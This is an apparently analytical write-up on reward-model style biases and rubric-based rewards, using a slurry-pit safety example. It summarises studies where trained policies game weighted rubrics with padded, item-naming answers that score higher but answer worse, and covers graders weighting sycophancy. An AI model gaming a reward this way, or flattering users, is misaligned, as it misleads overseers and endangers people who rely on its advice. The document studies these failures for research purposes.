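The team then tried to correct the models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on the resulting pairs. This teaches a model, for example, that vagueness doesn't make an answer better. They used at most 1,000 such pairs per feature.

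The average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness (about 23 percentage points) and jargon (17). RewardBench scores hardly changed. Conflict on structure, which was already low, rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The 95% interval for that change runs from −5.4 to +14.9 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

Correcting a preference for jargon carries a risk for safety advice that the study did not examine. Its jargon rewrites replaced plain words with technical ones, for example describing healthy blood pressure as "hemodynamic homeostasis". A reward model trained to subtract points for technical vocabulary might also subtract them when an answer names hydrogen sulphide, the gas that can kill the farmer.

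### Predictions for frameworks and checklists

In this research, "structure" means visible layout, such as a numbered list, which is narrower than its meaning in "structured framework". A general checklist has that layout too. If both answers are lists, the models' strongest preference, which is for visible layout, should largely cancel out, and the outcome depends on weaker preferences.

The table applies the four measured preferences to the slurry-pit answers. The last column is inference because none of the questions was chosen to test practical safety advice.

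| Feature | Answer that usually has more of it | How often the four models preferred more of it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| List layout | Neither, if both are lists | 89.5% | Little effect between two lists, but strongly favours a list over prose |
| Technical terms | Framework | 47.5% | No consistent direction |
| Breadth without detail | Checklist | About 61% | Moderately favours the checklist |
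| Length | Framework | 60.1% | Moderately favours the framework |

The vagueness result comes closest to comparing a framework with a checklist. GPT-4o was instructed to write a vague version that mentioned a wider range of aspects without going into detail, and another that explained the most relevant aspect in depth. The paper's example question is how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The vague answer makes a general remark under each of several headings, such as data, approaches, applications and challenges. People preferred the more specific answer, while the reward models preferred the vague one.

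But the specific answer in that example is continuous prose, so the models could have been responding to the headings. An LLM judge might favour breadth for a different reason, if its rubric gives points for each item named.

The prediction for length doesn't hold for all reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a verbose version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An older DeBERTa model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one much more often when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models chose it less often when it was verbose, and the paper suggests that data selected to remove a preference for long answers had overcorrected for it.

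The verbose answers went through an extra rewrite, which could have made them worse. But the reward models all scored the same texts, so the extra rewrite can't explain why the models reacted in opposite directions. If a framework is longer than the checklist because it describes the gas test, one reward model could therefore raise its score for the added length while another lowers it.

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A framework's conditions, such as not entering without breathing apparatus, are firm requirements, so they should not trigger the same penalty. But an honest answer may need to express uncertainty about whether a particular pit is safe, and that might lower its score even where the uncertainty protects the farmer.

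### Separating content from layout

The expected effects can add up or cancel out, so comparing a single framework with a single checklist can't show which feature caused the result. Writing each answer both as a list and as prose separates the effect of layout from that of content. Suppose two reward models give these invented scores.

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Framework as a list | 1.2 | 0.6 |
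| Framework as prose | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Checklist as a list | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Checklist as prose | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The content effect is the framework's score minus the checklist's score in the same layout. For model A, it is 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8 when both are lists and 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 when both are prose. For model B, it is −0.3 in both layouts. The layout effect is the list version's score minus the prose version's score for the same content, which is +0.3 for model A and +0.9 for model B.

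| Comparison | Margin of model A | Margin of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the same layout | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Framework as prose, checklist as a list | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Framework as a list, checklist as prose | +1.1 | +0.6 |

In the second row, model B scores the checklist 1.2 points higher than the framework, but 0.9 of those points come from layout and only 0.3 from content. Putting the framework into a list would remove most of the margin, but a researcher who saw only this pair might conclude that the model undervalues specialist procedure.

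In the third row, both models score the framework higher, model A mainly because of its content and model B only because it is a list. So two reward models can rank a pair of answers the same way and still score the advice in opposite ways.

The first row shows that the models still disagree about content when the layouts match. The disagreement is small, since −0.3 corresponds to a 43% probability that the framework wins, and retraining model B with another random seed might reverse it.

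In this simple example, layout has the same effect on both answers. In practice, numbering might help a framework more because its steps have an order, and the four scores would show whether it does. If putting the framework into a list added 0.9 points and doing the same to the checklist added only 0.4, the framework would gain an extra 0.5 points from layout.

### RM-Bench and opposite preferences for style

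*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger grid of this kind for correct and incorrect answers. It presents each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown (simple markup for headings, bold type and lists). Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, both answers have the same style in the three "Normal" ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Hard" ones.

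In 2024 results for nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall accuracy. It was right in 89.0% of Easy comparisons but only 46.6% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A newer Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters has since reached 60.0% on the Hard comparisons.

The detailed results for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 on general questions show what was behind such figures.

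| Style of the correct answer | Incorrect answer concise | Incorrect answer detailed | Incorrect answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

A concise correct answer almost never scored higher than a detailed incorrect one. Markdown mattered less, though adding it only to the incorrect answer still lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 49.7%.

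The RATE result that length bias may be mainly an artefact came partly from the same reward model, FsfairX. It is compatible with the RM-Bench result if FsfairX rewards extra information, including false information, more than extra words. RM-Bench's concise answers are summaries of about 40 tokens, compared with about 350 for the detailed versions, so they also contain much less information, whereas the RATE rewrites were supposed to change only length. If so, FsfairX would favour a slurry pit framework that gives more details than the checklist, even if one of those details was the wrong oxygen limit.

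RM-Bench also shows that reward models can have opposite style preferences. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct was right in 57.5% of Easy comparisons and 69.4% of Hard ones, so it tended to favour the plainer answer. Its accuracy differs enough from Skywork's that the two must have disagreed on at least 31% of the Easy comparisons and 22% of the Hard ones. SOLAR's confidence also fell the most when Zang and colleagues gave answers a structured layout. If both models scored a framework written in prose and a checklist formatted as a list, SOLAR's preference for plain style would help the framework, and Skywork's opposite preference would help the checklist.

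### Correcting a preference for style

Several methods from 2026 reduce the influence of style without retraining the reward model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets Markdown. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method compares 500 answers, each with and without Markdown, to find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to Markdown. It then sets those features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer.

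Across six Llama-based reward models, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on average, and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of a shortcut, since correct answers in the Easy part are better formatted. Normal accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, which suggests that the models could still judge content.

The team also identified the Markdown features in one reward model and switched off the same features in the others. In a reward model from the Tulu family, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Normal accuracy had hardly changed when the team switched off features chosen for the Tulu model itself. Reward models with the same base can evidently contain similar layout features but use them differently, which is one possible explanation for why layout affects models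 A and B differently.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct for five features at once: length, number of paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. They find the neurons whose activity rises or falls with each feature, fewer than 2% of the total, and fix them at their median values. They compare this method, called CIRM, with two simpler corrections for length. One subtracts 0.001 points from the score for each character. The other estimates how the score varies with length and removes that variation.

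| Reward model and correction | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B, no correction | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, no correction | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX, penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 80.1% |

CIRM largely avoids the loss on Easy comparisons but changes little on Hard ones, where FsfairX got slightly worse. In a separate test, both reward models became less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraphs, although the method was meant to help in that case. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections for different features interfere with each other.

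In the last row of the table, the length correction went too far and made FsfairX favour shorter answers. The original and corrected versions have the same base model, training data and random seed, but they must disagree on at least 30% of Hard comparisons. Two developers using the same reward model could therefore get opposite rankings of a long framework and a short checklist, only because one of them corrected for length.

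The right correction also depends on the reward model and the questions. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares separate corrections for seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and hedging. For each new dataset, it estimates which features influence the scores most and adjusts the reward model's output layer accordingly, without using labels for which answers are better. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard part, by 18.0 on a set of real user votes selected because style and preference conflict, and by 6.9 on a third benchmark, which tests for judging biases. On the user votes, applying the same correction to every dataset raised accuracy by only about 10 points.

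The 18-point gain took average accuracy on the user votes from 32.8% to 50.8%. For most of the models, style had made the scores agree less with people's choices. With much of that influence removed, average accuracy was about the same as guessing, so apart from style, the scores contained little information about which answer people preferred in these difficult pairs.

The corrections did not clearly make the reward models agree more, either. Before correction, their accuracy on the user votes ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%, so the least and most accurate models must have disagreed on at least 30% of pairs. Afterwards the range was 39.7% to 69.6%, which implies nearly the same minimum. Actual disagreement may have fallen, since these are only lower limits. But two models that both become more accurate on style conflicts may still rank a framework and a checklist differently.

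Some preferences are harder to remove. Fein and colleagues average a reward model's internal state over answers with a feature and over answers without it, and take the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the internal state $h$ before the model produces a score:

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer position. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models, and the paper attributes this to those features being entangled with others. A preference for vague breadth may well be similarly hard to reduce, because breadth sometimes makes an answer good.

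Retraining can instead strengthen the response to content. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model which qualities matter for a question, then have it improve or worsen an answer in one of those qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. They also train it on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties, so that it learns to ignore differences that don't help to answer the question.

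For the slurry pit, this could produce a pair in which one framework includes the gas test and the other omits it. But the language model would have to identify the gas test as important. If it listed only clarity and completeness, the new training pairs might reward a tidier checklist.

### From refusals to practical advice

SteerRM lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's safety questions by only 0.8 points on average. Sun and colleagues say this is because safety judgements depend on strong signals in the content, which outweigh formatting. If that were also true of practical advice, layout would hardly affect how a reward model ranks a framework against a checklist.

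The small change alone doesn't establish this, because a domain average can stay nearly constant even where formatting matters a great deal. The averages for general questions, mathematics and code also changed by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, because gains on Hard comparisons offset losses on Easy ones.

The high starting level is better evidence that style rarely misled Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions. The model averaged 95.7% on safety in the original RM-Bench results, so it must have been right in at least 87% of the Hard comparisons, even if it made no mistakes on the Easy and Normal ones. The evidence is weaker for the Tulu model, whose safety average of 83.5% is compatible with a Hard accuracy just above 50%.

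These questions, like RewardBench's safety section, test the choice between answering and refusing. They consist of 157 harmless questions with alarming wording and 284 harmful requests. A refusal and a set of instructions differ in almost all their content, so a reward model can tell them apart regardless of layout. Nadaf measured an average margin of 9.4 for an older Skywork model on pairs like these. A layout effect of 0.9, as in the invented model B, would not reverse a margin of that size.

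Two permissible answers about a slurry pit are more like RM-Bench's general questions, where both answers address the question and one contains a factual error. The published averages imply that the same Skywork model was right in at most about 40% of Hard comparisons on those questions. It was good at recognizing refusals in any style, but it often scored the answer with the error higher when that answer had the more elaborate style.

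The safety result therefore probably doesn't carry over to practical advice. A long answer may leave out only one important line, such as a gas test, and that omission is less obvious than the difference between helping and refusing. If the reward model gives that line little weight, list markers and headings could decide the ranking, and a correction such as SteerRM might then change the result much more than it did for refusals.

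## Scoring with written criteria instead of a learned reward

If a reward model gives too little weight to the line about a gas test, a developer can make the test a written criterion and have a grader, usually an LLM judge, check each answer for it. The policy then trains on the grader's score instead of a learned reward. This leaves less room for accidental preferences, such as for lists and jargon. But people still have to choose the criteria, their weights and how to combine them, and two rubrics can rank the same two answers in opposite order.

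### From criteria to a score

A grader usually judges each criterion separately, multiplies each verdict by a weight and adds up the results. A criterion has a negative weight if it describes something that an answer should avoid. With $s_i$ equal to 1 if criterion $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ for its weight, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula as

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

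The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1. Negative results count as 0.

Rubrics also differ in where their criteria come from. Some use general criteria, such as helpfulness or the absence of hate speech, that apply to every question. Others use criteria that a person or a language model wrote for one question, or criteria taken from a field's own standards, such as a regulator's procedure or a clinical guideline. These sources can overlap, for example when a physician writes criteria for one patient's question, but a criterion written for one question doesn't necessarily contain specialist knowledge.

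The slurry-pit answers show how much the choice can matter. Suppose a developer writes two rubrics, a general one for workplace safety and a specialist one for slurry pits. The specialist criteria follow the official guidance behind the framework, but the general criteria and all the weights are invented for this example.

| General rubric | Weight | Framework | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends protective clothing | 2 | No | Yes |
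| Makes sure someone knows where the worker is | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to call a professional | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a first-aid kit | 1 | No | Yes |
| Warns about slips and falls | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

| Specialist rubric | Weight | Framework | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a test for oxygen and dangerous gases | 3 | Yes | No |
| Rules out entry without breathing apparatus | 3 | Yes | No |
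| Requires ventilation before and during entry | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives the lower limit for oxygen | 1 | No | No |
| Provides a way to call for help | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | 9/10 = 0.90 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

The checklist scores 0.25 higher than the framework under the general rubric, but the framework scores 0.80 higher under the specialist rubric. The grader judged every item correctly under both rubrics, so a better grader would not remove the disagreement.

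A general rubric could do better with a criterion such as "deals with the main hazard". But a judge that couldn't identify gas as the main hazard in a slurry pit might still accept the checklist. The judge has to supply the specialist knowledge unless whoever writes the criteria includes it.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI adopted written criteria for safety training early. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain how it works. Researchers break the desired behaviour down into short statements that are true or false of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The method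 then adds the weighted probabilities to the score of an ordinary reward model, which developers have trained only for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

To fit the weights, the team generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, the four were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules determined how the answers should rank, and the fitting procedure looked for weights that scored each better answer at least one point above each worse one. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions. The smallest grader model judged 43.8% of the statements correctly, and the largest 93.6%.

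In a human evaluation, the policy trained this way avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and unnecessary refusals in 97.0%. A policy trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content every time but avoided unnecessary refusals in only 84.7%. The team also found that human labels can contain mistakes. When rating answers about self-harm, some annotators preferred those with a US hotline number, which would not help someone in another country.

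These rules mainly cover whether and how to refuse. The framework and the checklist both answer the question, so the rules may add the same amount to both scores. The ranking would then depend on the underlying reward model. One statement, that the answer is complete and accurate, could distinguish them if the grader could take the gas into account.

OpenAI says the method works well for clear rules but is harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. The steps for entering a pit are fairly clear rules, so a developer could write statements about them. Neither publication tests the method on this kind of advice.

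### Criteria written for each question

Writing rules by hand for every kind of question would take too long, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write them. Its "checklists" are rubrics for scoring answers of any form.

Four small language models first wrote answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 real user requests. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes/no questions, and rated each question's importance from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the criteria were that the text is in Spanish and the translation is accurate and complete.

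The same large model scored each answer on each criterion from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. When a short program could check a criterion, such as whether a certain word appears, the team averaged the program's result with the model's score. The final score was the weighted average over all criteria. The team kept the 40% of answer pairs with the largest difference on at least one criterion and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

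For comparison, the team trained the same policy on pairs chosen by two learned reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (share of cases with every constraint met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
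| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

The written criteria improved results on all four tests, and on a fifth that mostly checks format. They did best on the tests of detailed instructions. Skywork led on both tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates the result.

The large judge model alone can't explain the gains, because when it scored answers without the criteria, the policy reached only 76.1 on InFoBench, lower than before training. The criteria helped most with constraints on an answer's content, such as a request to consider inflation as well. Training with the criteria raised the share of those cases in which the policy met every constraint from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. The paper suggests that the criteria lead a policy to attend to the whole request.

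The two kinds of score also differ on answers of similar quality. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", Skywork gave one sentence about a forest 33.1 and another 8.0, while the judge with the criteria gave them 97.3 and 96.6. A learned reward model can therefore score two answers far apart when a rubric scores them almost equally, because the rubric has no criterion for whatever difference affected the reward model's scores.

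On the safety section of RewardBench, the written criteria were right in 71.4% of pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. The criteria and Skywork must therefore have disagreed on at least about 22% of those pairs. The paper's only comment is that the method is not designed as a substitute for safety training. The criteria probably did worse because they come from the request, and a good refusal of a harmful request would fail most criteria about fulfilling it.

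This could also affect practical advice. If a farmer asks how to enter a slurry pit, the obvious criteria are that the answer covers how to get in and how to free the pump. Advice to stay out and call a contractor might fail both.

Criteria written for one question can also be quite general. One of the paper's examples is a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. Its five criteria cover the topic itself, the inclusion of several effects, logical flow, relevance and concision, but none states what could go wrong at a fire.

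In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which suggests that overviews easily met many criteria. The team therefore added a criterion with the maximum weight to every rubric, requiring an answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material. A general checklist about a slurry pit resembles such an overview, but it might still meet this criterion because all its advice is on topic.

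### Criteria drawn from a constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) aimed for a rubric that covers nearly everything an assistant should do. They had a Claude model turn Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude AI models should behave, into 329 criteria. About 60% of these belong to the sections on helpfulness and avoiding harm. Each criterion covers one behaviour, so overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items.

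The experiments used 89 of the criteria and three language models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of answers on every criterion, then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the constitution as a whole. The team then fitted the criterion weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

The same criteria therefore led to three sets of weights, and some weights differed in sign. The weight on sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its judgement to suit the user, was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The team could see this error in the weights and correct it, whereas it would be hard to spot in a learned reward model. Policies trained with a penalty on sycophancy rated texts more consistently regardless of whether the user claimed to like them.

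The team compared the rubric with five learned reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, on about 800 answers to potentially harmful requests. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With Gemma or Qwen as the grader, the rubric agreed with the learned models about as closely as they agreed with one another. With GPT-OSS, the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on the other tasks, which covered political questions, feedback on texts and recommendations. The answers to harmful requests ranged from full compliance to outright refusal, so the closer agreement there may mostly reflect whether an answer complied or refused.

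Gaebler and colleagues warn that closer agreement with existing reward models is "not necessarily desirable", because those models can reward faults such as sycophancy. In the slurry pit case, if a learned model gives vague, broad answers higher scores, a rubric that ranks the framework first will agree with it less often, and the lower agreement would be evidence for the rubric.

In another experiment, the team altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Learned reward models passed this bias on to the policies, while rubric-based rewards mostly did not, because no criterion records which gender a recommendation favours. By the same logic, rubrics can also miss useful preferences. A rubric without a criterion about gas can learn little from experts who prefer answers with a gas test, except through other criteria that those answers tend to meet.

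### How weights can favour or drop a specialist criterion

The 89 criteria were mainly those whose scores varied enough in the experiments. The team measured variation by entropy, which is zero if every answer gets the same score and highest if the scores are spread evenly. They kept a criterion if its entropy was at least that of a yes/no item that holds for 10% of answers, or if they needed it to steer the policy's behaviour.

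Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, treat entropy in the opposite way. They had a language model rate 70,000 response pairs on ten general safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread, the less often they matched people's preferences, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96. They suggest this is because evenly spread ratings resemble guessing. The method therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of its ratings.

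That explanation may not hold for a specialist criterion. Suppose a criterion checks whether an answer requires breathing apparatus, and half of all answers about slurry pits meet it. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, and its weight is proportional to 0.71. A criterion that every answer meets has an entropy of 0 and a weight proportional to 1, although it can't change any ranking. Gaebler and colleagues' filter would keep the first criterion and drop the second. But if only one answer in a thousand concerned a confined space, the filter would drop the breathing apparatus criterion too.

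### Physicians' criteria and rubric gaming

Medicine already has rubrics written by physicians. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has criteria for each conversation and a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on. These consensus criteria cover whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. Clinicians often disagree about individual answers, so consensus criteria have an advantage over one physician's opinion. HealthBench Professional, a successor from 2026, uses real chats with clinicians. Recent evaluations on HealthBench penalize longer answers.

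The length penalty addresses a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines in detail. The study trained small Qwen models on medical questions with a weighted-sum rubric. A language model then scored their answers for coverage (how well they met HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria) and appropriateness (how well they met the consensus criteria, which the study had kept out of training).

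| Reward used to train the model (4 billion parameters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The first two rows score the same answers with different rubrics. The trained model scores higher than the untrained one on the criteria for each conversation but lower on the consensus criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model answered with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One of these requires that a referral not be buried in a long text.

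According to the study, the loss comes from adding up points across criteria. Deciding correctly whether the patient needs emergency care is much harder than reminding them to drink enough, but may earn the same number of points. The model can therefore lose the points for the decision and make them up with easy additions. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since shortening the answers by 42% raised appropriateness by only about one point.

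To test this without any training, the study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
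| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the rewards by about one point, so smaller effects are not meaningful. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important recommendation barely lowered the reward. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, and naming an item without adding substance raised it 32% as much. That share was 13% in dialogue, and naming had no detectable effect in writing or science.

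A general checklist is almost entirely named items, so a rubric of this kind can reward it for very little content, although merely raising the right topic was not enough. The slurry-pit checklist about gloves and boots would still do badly under the specialist rubric because it names the wrong items. But a policy could learn to list "ventilation, gas monitor, breathing apparatus" without explaining when to use them or when to stay out, and a lenient judge could give that list nearly full marks. A specialist rubric protects against this only if its criteria require conditions, such as no entry without breathing apparatus, and the judge enforces them.

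### Scoring a whole step of the protocol at once

In the protocol-level rubric, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the phases of a procedure. For urgent medical questions, these are ruling out dangerous causes, examining the patient further and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains.

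For the slurry pit, one group could contain the gas test, breathing apparatus and ventilation, with a combined weight of 8. Another could contain the oxygen limit and a way to call for help, with a weight of 2. This example omits failure clauses.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Original framework | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Framework without breathing apparatus | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Framework without breathing apparatus, but with the oxygen limit | 0.70 | 0.20 |
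| General checklist | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A framework that would send the farmer in without breathing apparatus still scores 0.60 under the sum, and 0.70 if it quotes the oxygen limit. The grouped rubric caps the score at 0.20 until the framework includes the apparatus.

Grouping the criteria also changes the incentives during training. Suppose that a policy's answers include ventilation 90% of the time, a gas test 90% of the time and breathing apparatus 20% of the time, independently of one another. Under the sum, making either the gas test or the breathing apparatus 10 percentage points more common raises the expected reward by 0.03. Under the grouped version, it raises the expected reward by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.014 for the gas test and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.065 for the breathing apparatus. The policy therefore gains about 4.5 times as much from improving the step it usually omits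 as from improving the one it usually includes.

The result depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the oxygen limit belonged to the first group, the original framework would fail that group for leaving out a number and would score 0.10, the same as the general checklist. A similar problem occurred in the study when all the criteria were in one group. In about two thirds of the sets of answers to the same question, every answer received the same reward, so the policy could not learn from them.

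The evidence doesn't show that criteria must be met jointly to earn credit. In medicine, partial credit for each group gave an appropriateness score of 36.3, and a single overall score for the unchanged list gave 36.7, both practically the same as the protocol-level rubric. Avoiding rewarding each criterion separately therefore seems to be enough in medicine. In science, the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5 points, while simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

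Under the protocol-level rubric, naming an item earned 6% as many points as adding real substance, down from 32%. If the study calculated both percentages from the same edits, part of the drop came from added substance earning more than before, about 37 points instead of 23. That would fit the finding that the model still wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points, no more than naming an item raised it. Appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model's cautious answers met fewer of the criteria for each conversation. All these scores come from language models, so they don't show whether patients would be better off.

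### Changing the words of the rubric

A judge's verdict can depend on how the criteria are phrased, even when the answers and labels stay the same. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, tested this with 520 answers to finance questions. People had labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and each judge evaluated the answers under three rubrics. One focused on whether the answer carries out a harmful behaviour, one on whether it violates a stated policy, and one on whether it helps someone with a malicious goal in a regulated field.

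| Judge | Harmful behaviour | Policy violation | Regulated field | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 75.00% | 59.62% | 84.23% | 24.61 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.19% | 87.31% | 63.65% | 23.66 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.96% | 92.23% | 92.31% | 1.35 |
| Lim and colleagues' judge | 94.23% | 94.12% | 94.88% | 0.76 |

Llama-Guard must have changed its verdict on at least 128 of the 520 answers when the policy rubric replaced the one for regulated fields. Llama-Guard had its worst result with the policy rubric and GuardReasoner had its best, so no single wording worked best for every judge.

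To make their own judge more stable, Lim and colleagues trained it first on examples with one fixed rubric, then on a growing share of examples with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for individual answers. This gradual schedule gave a range of 0.76 points, compared with 1.44 for training on the fixed rubric alone and 3.60 for mixing both kinds from the start.

As with the accuracies on RMGAP, stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. This judge could still have changed its verdict on up to 11% of the answers between two rubrics. A small range was the right goal because all three rubrics were supposed to lead to the same labels, but a judge that ignored the rubric would also have a range of zero. For the slurry pit, however, a good judge should change its preference between a general and a specialist rubric.

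Some reward models are designed to score answers against written criteria. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a written safety policy along with the conversation and returns a score between 0 and 1. A developer can change the policy without retraining the reward model. In training, the team added or removed categories of forbidden content, which could change the correct label for the same answer. They also paired strict and lenient versions of a rule to teach the model degrees of severity.

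Language models wrote the strict and lenient rules, and they didn't always follow instructions, so the team kept a pair only if the strict rule caught nearly everything the lenient one did. In a manual check of 100 of these pairs, 85% had the intended order. On two benchmarks with policies that developers can change, the model's F1 scores, which account for both missed violations and false alarms, were 94.6% and 75.8%.

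Two developers using such a model could get opposite rankings from the same weights if they supplied different policies. A farm adviser could supply the condition that nobody enters a slurry pit without breathing apparatus. However, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on conversations from datasets about harmful content, where a violation is usually something the answer contains. The general checklist contains nothing harmful but is dangerous because of what it leaves out. A developer would need to test whether the model lowers the score for a missing step before relying on it for this kind of advice.

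## Human and expert ratings of safety answers

Written criteria and preference labels both come from people, so two reward models could rank the slurry-pit answers differently because their raters disagreed. How much of the models' disagreement this explains depends on how often qualified people differ about which answer is safer, and on whether their choices measure safety.

### What clinicians choose and what they rate as safe

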